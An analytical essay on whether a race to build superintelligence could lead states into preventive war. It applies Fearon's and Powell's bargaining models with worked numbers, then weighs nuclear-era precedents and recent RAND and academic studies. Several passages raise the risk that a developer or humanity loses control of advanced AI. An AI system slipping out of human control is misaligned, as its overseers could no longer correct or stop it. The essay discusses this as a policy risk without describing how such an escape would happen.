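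Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism explains other kinds of war, such as a surprise attack by a state that would lose a large advantage by waiting. What they have in common is a large, rapid shift in power. He also worked out how large it has to be. Call the two states 1 and 2, with state 1 rising. Let M₁ and M₂ be what each can secure by fighting, B the total value of everything at stake now and in future, and δ the weight of next year compared with this year. Bargaining must fail if

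δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side is how much more state 1 will be able to take by force next year, and the right side is how much the two states together would save by not fighting.

If war would destroy a share d of the prize and both states are patient, no deal can prevent war when the rising state's chance of victory will increase by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, that threshold is 25 percentage points. Between equals, the chance can increase by at most 50 points, from even odds to certainty, so some deal could always prevent a war that would destroy a third or more of the prize.

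A nuclear war would presumably destroy far more than a third. That is a good reason to expect nuclear-armed rivals to keep the peace, but only as long as the weaker side can still make war that destructive. Powell's condition marks the point beyond which no deal could work, but war can break out well before that point if the rising state sets the later terms, as it does in Fearon's model.

### A worked example with AI

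A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It treats the commitment problem as the more serious of Fearon's two reasons for war.

Suppose one state leads in AI and its rival is considering war now. The prize they are competing for is worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, so holding all of it forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The rival would win the whole prize for good with probability 0.5 and lose 2 in the fighting, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to it.

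If the rival keeps the peace, the leader can offer it at most the whole prize for this year, worth 1. From next year there are two possibilities. If power stays balanced, war is still worth 3 to the rival, so the leader offers terms worth 3 and no more. If the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and exploits it, the rival gets 0. Let x be the chance of that. Peace is then worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − x) = 1 + 2.7(1 − x)

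The rival does better by going to war when the value of war, 3, exceeds the value of peace. This happens when x, the chance it gives to the leader gaining the advantage, exceeds 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26. A chance of a little over one in four is therefore enough, even if the leader hands over everything this year as compensation.

Both states would still be better off with an enforceable promise. If they could bind themselves to an even split forever, each would get 5. War gives the rival only 3, and it gives the leader 3 too if the leader also loses 2 by fighting. The promise fails because a leader with a decisive advantage could take 10 and would have no reason to settle for 5.

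When x is below 0.26, a large enough concession can keep the peace. The rival needs a share of 0.3 + 2.7x this year, which is 0.3 if there is no danger, 0.57 if x is 10 per cent and 0.84 if x is 20 per cent. The leader would gain by conceding this share, since peace on these terms leaves it with 7. But few governments could persuade their voters or generals to give a rival most of what the two countries are competing for because of a 20 per cent chance that the rival will lose later. If the leader offers only the usual 0.3, the rival does better by going to war whenever x is above zero.

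The cost of war makes a large difference. A costlier war also lowers what the leader has to offer next year, so both sides of the comparison change:

| Cost of war to the rival | Value of war now | War pays when x exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | never |

At a cost of 4, this year's prize alone is worth as much to the rival as a war.

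The threshold also depends on who sets the later terms. The 0.26 threshold is based on the leader setting them, so that the rival never gets more than it could win by fighting. If the rival could instead claim everything above the leader's war value, its position from next year would be worth 7 unless the leader gained the advantage, and war would be the better choice only if x exceeded about 0.68. Powell's condition gives the same threshold.

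The danger in the example is all or nothing, but a smaller, certain shift in power can have the same effect. In Fearon's model, the rival does better by fighting now when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the leader's chances of winning a war now and later, and c is what the rival loses by fighting. With the numbers used here, a rise in the leader's chance from 50 to 58 per cent is enough, because the rival would bargain from a weaker position in every later year.

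A rival that is already weak has less reason to attack. If its chance of winning were 30 per cent, war would be worth only 1 to it, and it would never choose to fight. So the rough equality that might have helped a deal in 1946 also makes preventive war more attractive to the side that expects to fall behind.

### What the example leaves out

A rival worried about the leader's AI has options that would harm it less than war, such as hacking or sabotaging data centres, but these may only delay the leader. Suppose the rival gets its usual 0.3 this year and can postpone the leader's breakthrough by one year. Its expected loss of 2.7x then arrives a year later, which saves it only 0.27x. At x = 0.26 the delay is worth about 0.07, so an attack makes sense only if the rival would lose less than that by carrying it out. If the rival could use the delay to catch up and remove the threat for good,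 sabotage would be worth the full 2.7x, or about 0.7. How much risk a saboteur will take therefore depends on what it expects to do with the extra time.

The example also treats each state as one person, but Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for its country if winning would help it stay in office. Separately, he describes how a state may attack because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might push the United States into war or dictatorship. An AI race with no end could create similar pressure.

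The example also leaves out the chance that the leader loses control of its own AI. The rival would then be worse off than under a dominant leader, so this risk gives it another reason to stop the leader. The risk also gives the leader a reason to stop itself, which it would not have in a pure contest for dominance.

### How joining a checkpoint shifts power

States often bargain over sources of power, so a state that makes a concession is weaker in the next round of bargaining. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared he might later use the islands to pressure them, and the Winter War followed.

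Joining a checkpoint would be a concession of this kind. A member would reveal where its chips are, stop its most advanced AI training and perhaps accept a mechanism that can shut down its data centres. Even if the checkpoint's operator wanted nothing more at the start, it could later demand, for instance, access to military systems or a say in which industries may use AI. The member would then be in a poor position to refuse.

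In a later model that Powell describes, Fearon found that states bargaining over territory never fight if each concession changes the balance of power only a little. The stronger side asks for a little more each time, and the weaker side always does just as well by accepting as by fighting. But if a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, causes a jump in power of any size, it can lead to war. In Powell's revision, war always destroys a share d of the prize, and the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to lead to war.

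Reporting the number of chips in a country probably gives rivals little extra power over it, but handing over the ability to switch them all off seems likely to give them much more. A checkpoint needs that ability to enforce a refusal, so at least one step towards it will be hard to divide into smaller concessions.

Still, a state that fears the consequences of joining can usually stay out, which would harm it much less than a war. So if the checkpoint is negotiated, the most likely effect of the commitment problem is that nobody signs. War becomes more likely when the checkpoint goes ahead without the state's consent, because staying out no longer prevents the shift in power.

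A checkpoint could also reduce the danger. If it stopped everyone, including its own operators, no member could use AI to gain a decisive advantage over the others. Suppose, as an invented example, that Beijing puts the chance of American dominance at 30 per cent if the race goes on. A checkpoint cuts that to 5 per cent but adds a 10 per cent chance that the United States captures the checkpoint itself. The total falls to 15 per cent, which is below the 0.26 threshold. If Beijing instead puts the chance of capture at 30 per cent, the total rises to 35 per cent. Both governments could therefore agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about the checkpoint, because they judge the chance of capture differently.

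The shift could also favour the state that is behind. If the United States paused and China used the pause to catch up, Washington would be the declining power, with the stronger motive to break the agreement or act before its lead disappeared.

A charter could forbid the operator to abuse its position, but Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* why such promises are weak in the case of AI. In their model, a state promises not to use a decisive advantage against its rival. An aggressive government keeps that promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. In the worked example, a dominant leader that takes the whole prize raises its share from 7 to 10, so the penalty would have to be at least 3, which is worth three full years of the prize.

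It is hard to find a penalty large enough to make a state keep its promise once it has a decisive advantage. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings, but such a state may no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. They also point out that intentions change. A president may make a promise sincerely but leave office before the country gains its advantage, and officials who acquire that much power may start to want things they had not wanted before.

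The theory does allow for ways to avoid war. A rising state can give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they allowed their rivals compensating gains, and AI may offer other ways to limit a lead. Fearon also mentions that the declining state could bind itself to fight later if its rival demanded too much. The rival would then gain little from its new strength, and there would be no need for a war now. Nuclear weapons might make such a threat believable.

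### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

In the worked example, the rival ends up with 0 once the leader has a decisive strategic advantage. A nuclear-armed rival might keep much more, because it could still destroy the leader's cities. If it could keep 1.5, it would do better by going to war only if x exceeded about 0.52. If it could keep 2.3, war would never be its better option, even if it were certain to fall behind. The dispute over whether AI can overcome nuclear deterrence is therefore partly about whether a preventive war could make sense at all.

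People who expect a decisive advantage usually argue that once AI systems can do most of the research that produces better AI, a small lead could grow into one that nobody can close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews this debate. It cites MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade unless the world agrees to slow down. It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought that, once AI outperforms humans at most tasks, there would be at least an even chance of technology advancing more than ten times faster within five years.

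The first state to build superintelligence might be able to locate all of its rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that AI could break nuclear deterrence, as have Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the first project to build a superintelligence might be able to take over the world.

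Thirty years after his paper on the causes of war, Fearon argued the other side in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He intends his argument to apply to everything from current AI to superintelligence. He says a state could escape nuclear deterrence only if it could destroy its opponent's weapons before they launched or stop nearly all of them afterwards.

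A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned, and the attacker could never rehearse against the real target. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per launcher, that chance would be about 90 per cent. So better AI could matter a lot, but without a realistic test the attacker would not know which figure was right, and it could lose a city if it guessed wrong.

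The defender could also adapt by adding decoys, choosing at random where to send its forces, or cutting its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. No intelligence, however capable, could predict the random choices before they were made. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

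Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. A defender that could shoot down every missile would still have to stop nuclear devices that arrive by other means. He notes that traffickers smuggle huge quantities of drugs past determined governments, and that a state could smuggle small bombs the same way. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

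Fearon also argues that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let the leader march into a nuclear-armed rival's capital. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can keep bidding.

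Patell and Guest cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani, as well as Coates, for the view that a decisive advantage would require meeting several demanding technical conditions. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below what it regards as disastrous. For example, an attacker with a 99 per cent success rate against 100 launchers would, on average, leave one intact. Coates concludes that powerful AI alone would probably not give a country a decisive advantage.

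Rendall and colleagues object that something hard to imagine need not be improbable, since people once found viruses hard to imagine. They write that asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it does not address Fearon's specific arguments, and it would support almost any prediction about superintelligence equally well. An attacker would still have to build its weapons in factories and get them past physical obstacles.

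Fearon's argument is most convincing for a large, well-hidden arsenal whose owner has time to respond. It is weaker if AI progress is very fast and the arsenal is small or easy to find, since countermeasures take time to build. Fearon concedes that his argument would fail if AI could brainwash or extort the people who control the weapons, although he thinks AI-driven propaganda would mostly spread distrust and division.

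Deterrence also does not protect everything a state cares about. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons let a state resist coercion on its vital interests, but he accepts that an AI leader might seize marginal territory. In his 1995 theory, a state that does not fear conquest can still have a motive for preventive war if it expects to have to accept a much worse peace. So even if nuclear powers cannot be disarmed, a state falling behind its rival could still fear a future in which it survives but loses every lesser dispute. Whether that would justify a war depends on how much the state expects to lose, and the cost of war against a nuclear-armed leader would probably be far above 4 on the scale of the worked example.

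### Why a false belief can still cause a war

In the worked example, x stands for what the rival believes, whether or not the belief is true. Karl Mueller of RAND, the American research institute that published the work by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. A government that wrongly thinks its nuclear weapons are about to become useless has the same reason to attack as one that is right.

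The leading state's beliefs also matter. If it wrongly thinks it can disarm its rival, it may push much harder in a crisis than it should, and the rival may still be able to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues warn that analysts cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side could enter a war thinking it will probably win.

The rival's x combines several beliefs, of which Patell and Guest separate three: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on the way to getting one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. The rival's x is roughly the product of the probabilities it gives to these beliefs, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. A government that puts each at 50 per cent has an x of 12.5 per cent, well under the threshold of 26 per cent. At 65 per cent each, x is about 27 per cent and war becomes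 the better choice. Moderate changes in several judgements could therefore lead the rival to choose war, while strong doubt about any one of them would keep x below the threshold and preserve peace.

Washington does not fully control how rivals judge it, because they may not distinguish between the American government and the companies that build the leading AI systems. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with the power of the American state.

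Public statements can make matters worse. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Officials in Beijing may dismiss the slogan as campaign talk, but they have no better reason to believe an American reassurance that requires no sacrifice. In Fearon's model, such statements normally change nothing, because a state would say whatever got it the best deal.

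False beliefs can also help keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues suggest that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it. Mueller thinks China might be content to let American companies reach the goal first and then put the technology to better use. Fearon expects few leaders to plan a nuclear first strike just because AI has made one more likely to succeed. He worries more that each side will fear the other's first strike during an intense crisis.

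More openness about AI progress might correct some of the mistakes. Sarah Kreps, who also wrote a chapter of the RAND collection, believes the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. But in Fearon's model of preventive war, both sides already agree about how power will shift, which is part of why they fight. Openness would calm a government that has overestimated its rival's prospects, but it would alarm one that has underestimated them.

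## When a rival would strike first

By the arithmetic in the last section, a rival does better by going to war once it thinks the leader has more than about a one-in-four chance of gaining a decisive advantage. No state has yet faced that choice over AI. The closest precedent is how states responded when an enemy was building its first atomic bomb. They sometimes attacked, more often considered attacking, and never attacked a great power's programme in peacetime.

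### Preventive and pre-emptive strikes

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival has no plans to attack anyone. A pre-emptive strike is an attack by a state that believes its rival is about to attack. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's bombing of Egypt's airfields on 5 June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed near its border, although historians dispute whether Egypt really meant to attack. Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq was years away from a bomb. Writers often mix up the two words. For example, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls an attack on an unfinished superintelligence project "preemptive", but in the sense used here it would be preventive.

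A state has reason to pre-empt if it expects an attack within hours or days and thinks it would be much better off striking first. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states since 1816 and found only three that began this way: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War. He thought leaders usually hold back because striking first makes them look like the aggressor.

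AI could make striking first more tempting in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that autonomous weapons could knock out nuclear command systems especially fast, so nuclear powers would have to take ambiguous warnings more seriously. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker power might hand part of its launch decision to machines, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system. They also say that a state might go into a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces.

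A preventive attack can happen without a crisis, but only if leaders see the shift in power coming, think an attack would stop it, and fear waiting more than they fear retaliation.

China would probably know much about an American superintelligence project in advance. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects Beijing to follow American AI closely with capable spies, and doubts that American laboratories could keep their technical progress secret. But it also reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Beijing could therefore have good information about an American project and still not be alarmed by it.

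It is much more doubtful that an attack would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all, though. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence project would probably be concentrated in a few places to keep it secret, which would make it easier to destroy in one attack.

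Even leaders who expect an attack to succeed may be deterred by fear of retaliation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sets out three ways to avert attacks that match these beliefs fairly closely. A state can harden and hide its facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or offer reassurance and rewards that make peace look better than fighting.

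### Steps short of war

A government worried about a rival's AI project has options short of an open attack. It can spy on the project or steal its results, sabotage it through hacking or insiders, or interfere with its supplies of chips and power. It can also attack openly with conventional weapons.

Rivals may have less reason to attack the United States if they can steal its AI work. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the country cannot stop rivals from copying its work, they will keep pace, and if it can, they will have more reason to use force. But poor security also puts dangerous models in more hands.

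Sabotage usually only delays a rival's program. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran later installed many more. Mueller worries that a victim may be unable to prove who carried out a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination, so a threat to retaliate would deter such acts less than it would deter an air raid.

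Katzke and Futerman think a rival might expect to get away with a limited open attack, because Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war. A non-nuclear option could make war more likely, since it would look less dangerous to the attacker. They cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly went to war. Players don't suffer the losses of a real war, so the result probably overstates how readily real leaders would fight.

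### Trouble that the attempt itself could cause

Negotiating or building a single checkpoint could cause the dangers it is meant to prevent, because governments would react before the checkpoint had any power over them.

Rivals might rush to gain capabilities before the rules take effect. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests from 31 October. The United States then carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before the deadline. Companies do the same. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter American export controls.

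Under the MIRI draft, a developer would have good reason to finish its largest training runs before the treaty took effect. The incentive would be strongest under a treaty that let developers keep whatever they had already trained. Other governments might mistake this rush to beat the deadline for a bid for dominance. A short gap between announcing the limit and enforcing it would help, but great powers take a long time to negotiate a treaty, and everyone would know about the limit well before it was agreed.

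Governments might also hide a reserve as insurance. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

A useful AI reserve could be much smaller. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Those chips would cost about $31 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. A copy of a trained model would be even easier to hide.

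A government might hide a reserve of chips only as insurance against its rival cheating. Inspectors who found the chips could not tell this from preparation for a breakout, which is an attempt to leave or cheat on the agreement and gain a lead before others could respond. Both sides might therefore keep reserves, each knowing only that its own was defensive.

A rival's most dangerous reaction would be to attack while it still could. In the summer of 1941 Washington tried to restrain Japan by freezing its assets and cutting off its oil, about 80 per cent of which had come from the United States. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, so the embargo gave its leaders a deadline. They could give up their conquests in China, watch their navy run out of fuel, or fight while they still had oil, and they chose to fight.

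A state that expected to be at the mercy of a checkpoint could have reason to act before it was in place. Until then, the state could still bomb a rival's data centres, build its own chips in secret or refuse to cooperate, but it would lose most of those options afterwards. A checkpoint that gathered the world's most powerful chips into a few monitored sites would also make them easier to attack.

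Enforcement could itself involve a military strike. The MIRI draft allows limited military action, such as narrowly targeted airstrikes, as a last resort against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want this stated openly so that everyone understands the consequences of cheating, and they say that force should stop once the threat is gone. The prospect of airstrikes might deter a small country, but an airstrike on American or Chinese soil would be a preventive attack on a nuclear power, even if the treaty defined it as enforcement.

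### What states did about enemy bombs

When the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, some Americans wanted to use force to keep it that way. General Groves wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy an unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested a war to compel peace. The administration disowned his speech, and President Truman said a week later that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

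There were also practical objections to striking first. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent without forcing a surrender, and the Red Army might then have overrun Western Europe. Many officials also expected the American atomic monopoly to last longer than it did, so they did not see the shift in power coming in time.

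American officials gave more serious thought to attacking China. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify serious political damage or high military risks, and that bombing would probably only delay the programme. In 2000 the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed these debates from declassified records.

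On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test a nuclear bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. The United States and China had fought each other in Korea a decade earlier, and American officials regarded Mao Zedong as reckless, so American restraint was far from inevitable. But a first Chinese bomb did not threaten to disarm the United States, so the shift in power was much smaller than the one people now fear from AI.

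In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union did not attack. The episode may be the nearest historical parallel to an attack by one AI power on another, because China already had a small nuclear arsenal and the Soviet Union had real reason to fear China.

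On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s dropped 16 bombs on Iraq's Osirak reactor and destroyed it. Israeli leaders had hurried because they thought they would soon lose the chance to strike. They expected Iraq to start the reactor within months, after which bombing it could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

People still argue about whether Israel's strike on Iraq's reactor worked. Dan Reiter reports that Iraq's nuclear programme grew afterwards from about 400 people to about 7,000, working in secret. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a determined weapons effort. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended that effort. Israel also destroyed a Syrian reactor in September 2007, and Syria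 did not rebuild it, so a strike does not always make a programme grow.

Iran is the latest case. Israel attacked its nuclear sites and scientists on 13 June 2025. On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on Fordow and Natanz, and American missiles hit Isfahan. Iran launched hundreds of missiles at Israel and fired on an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. In a leaked early assessment, American military intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

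The strikes ended the IAEA inspectors' access to the key sites and did not settle the dispute. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, so AI infrastructure has already been a target in war.

In 2010, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled a dataset of states that attacked, or considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to do either when the two countries had recently fought, when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. By these measures, an American attack on China's AI programme would be somewhat more likely than a Chinese attack on America's, because China is the autocracy. But the dataset leaves out nuclear-armed targets, so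 it cannot show how much nuclear weapons deter such an attack.

Most of the peacetime attackers were also far stronger than their targets or already had nuclear weapons. No state has launched a disarming attack on a nuclear power, though Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War.

States have also accepted large losses of power. Britain let the United States overtake it without a war, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without attacking its rivals. The United States accepted a Soviet hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but chose a negotiated freeze, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, counted 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Critics dispute his choice of cases, but the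 four peaceful ones show that war is not automatic.

British leaders expected to live tolerably under American leadership, and Soviet leaders still had a huge nuclear arsenal that protected them from invasion. Japan's leaders in 1941 expected neither tolerable terms nor safety if they waited. What leaders feared from peace seems to explain these different choices better than the size of the shift in power does.

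### The trap in racing

Katzke and Futerman try to show that the assumptions behind the case for a race refute it. People who want the United States to build superintelligence first usually say that whoever has it will dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail* that whoever leads will have a decisive military advantage. The argument also assumes that governments understand this and care above all about survival, because otherwise there would be no rival to race against. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what would follow.

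If superintelligence gives its owner that much power, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence. Attacking data centres and chip factories would then be a rational way to stop it. The United States could avoid this risk only if its adversaries did not understand what superintelligence means, it could hide the project, or China thought its own chance of winning the race was good enough.

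The first of these contradicts the reason for racing. Hiding the project would be very hard, because a rival could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. That leaves a close race, in which almost nobody can risk slowing down for safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let Washington use some of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that he also assumes China will not start a preventive war before the United States gets there. A larger lead leaves more room for caution but also gives a rival more reason to attack.

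Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each races only if it expects the other to. This is the same situation as the "Trust" range in the model by Roussel and colleagues. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If their table is read to match their text, a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better when p is above one in nine.

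That very low threshold follows from the chosen payoffs, especially the tiny reward for winning alone. A leader who valued winning at 9 would need p to be above one half. If the leader valued it above 10, the game would no longer be a trust dilemma, because racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The argument therefore depends on how bad victory would be, and the paper gives two reasons to think it would be bad. The winner might lose control of its own AI, and the few people running the project might gain enough power to end democracy at home.

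They also give an example in which racing makes sense. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government that cares mainly about its own survival will race. If racing also brought a 12 per cent risk of a ruinous war, the combined risk of racing would be about 21 per cent, and the government should hold back. Inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 per cent would also make holding back the better choice.

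Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would give a lasting military lead only if capabilities jumped very quickly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. But a rival can only prevent a jump that it sees coming. War therefore requires that the rival have enough warning to attack but too little time to catch up. That could happen if, for example, Beijing learned that an American laboratory had automated AI research and was improving its systems every week. A race does not always create these conditions, so this step in the argument is weaker than the rest.

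### Losing, fighting or losing control

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) name three dangers in a race: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of AI altogether. They consider the last the most neglected danger in the study of international relations. They argue that building advanced AI carelessly is faster than building it safely, so the least cautious developer may win. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 projects aimed at general AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

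They are less certain about war than Katzke and Futerman are. They find it hard to imagine Washington or Beijing starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed. They think a government might take that risk again if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. A race would also raise the risk of war over Taiwan.

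The Cuban missile crisis gives mixed evidence on whether a rival would strike first. President Kennedy did accept a large risk, but he chose a naval blockade over the air attack that several advisers wanted, and he settled the crisis with a secret concession on American missiles in Turkey. He also had spy plane photographs of the missiles at their launch sites, whereas a data centre where an AI has begun to improve itself looks from above like any other.

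Rendall and colleagues also question whether there is a race. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and Washington has allowed some advanced chip exports to China. The researchers worry that constant American talk of a race could start one. If they are right, much of the danger lies in the future and governments can still avoid it.

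### The sceptical case from RAND

Patell and Guest observe that writers on preventive war over AI differ dramatically about how likely it is. Researchers at RAND have made much of the case for doubting that it is likely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that push states towards preventive attack and apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans across a wide range of tasks. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

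Mazarr, also at RAND, argues that a strike may never look worthwhile. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so there would be no single moment when a rival knew it must attack or lose forever. Scientific discoveries need testing and factories take time to build, so even real advances would take years to turn into power. He reads most reports on official Chinese thinking as evidence that Beijing sees a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

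Mazarr concedes that one side might still attack if it wrongly expected a sudden and complete advantage. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that in a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants who thought the first country to get it would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. Drawing on the work on preventive attack, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, answered the question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Warning officials about what AI may do could therefore make them more careful or more willing to attack.

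RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about what AGI will be like could make the pressure for a preventive attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The decisions not to attack in 1949 and 1964 fit the second possibility better. The attacks on Osirak and Iran fit the first, but both targeted countries without nuclear weapons.

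### Where they part company

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Katzke and Futerman ask what would happen if superintelligence gave a decisive advantage and every government knew it. The RAND researchers ask how likely war is, given that those conditions may never hold. Someone could accept both answers. If there is a 10 per cent chance that Beijing comes to believe an American advantage is imminent, and a 30 per cent chance that it would then attack, the risk of war by this route is 3 per cent. That can fairly be called low, but it would still be an enormous risk with nuclear weapons involved.

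The remaining dispute is about AI progress and military practicalities. If progress stays gradual, Mazarr's argument is strong, and there will be no obvious day on which to attack. If AI systems in one country begin to improve themselves quickly, and another country's spies find out in time, the history of nuclear restraint becomes a poor guide, because neither Washington in 1964 nor Moscow in 1969 thought it was about to lose everything. The sceptics are also probably right that bombing would not stop a large, dispersed AI programme, but that argument weakens if a project moves into a few secure sites, whether for secrecy or because a checkpoint requires it.

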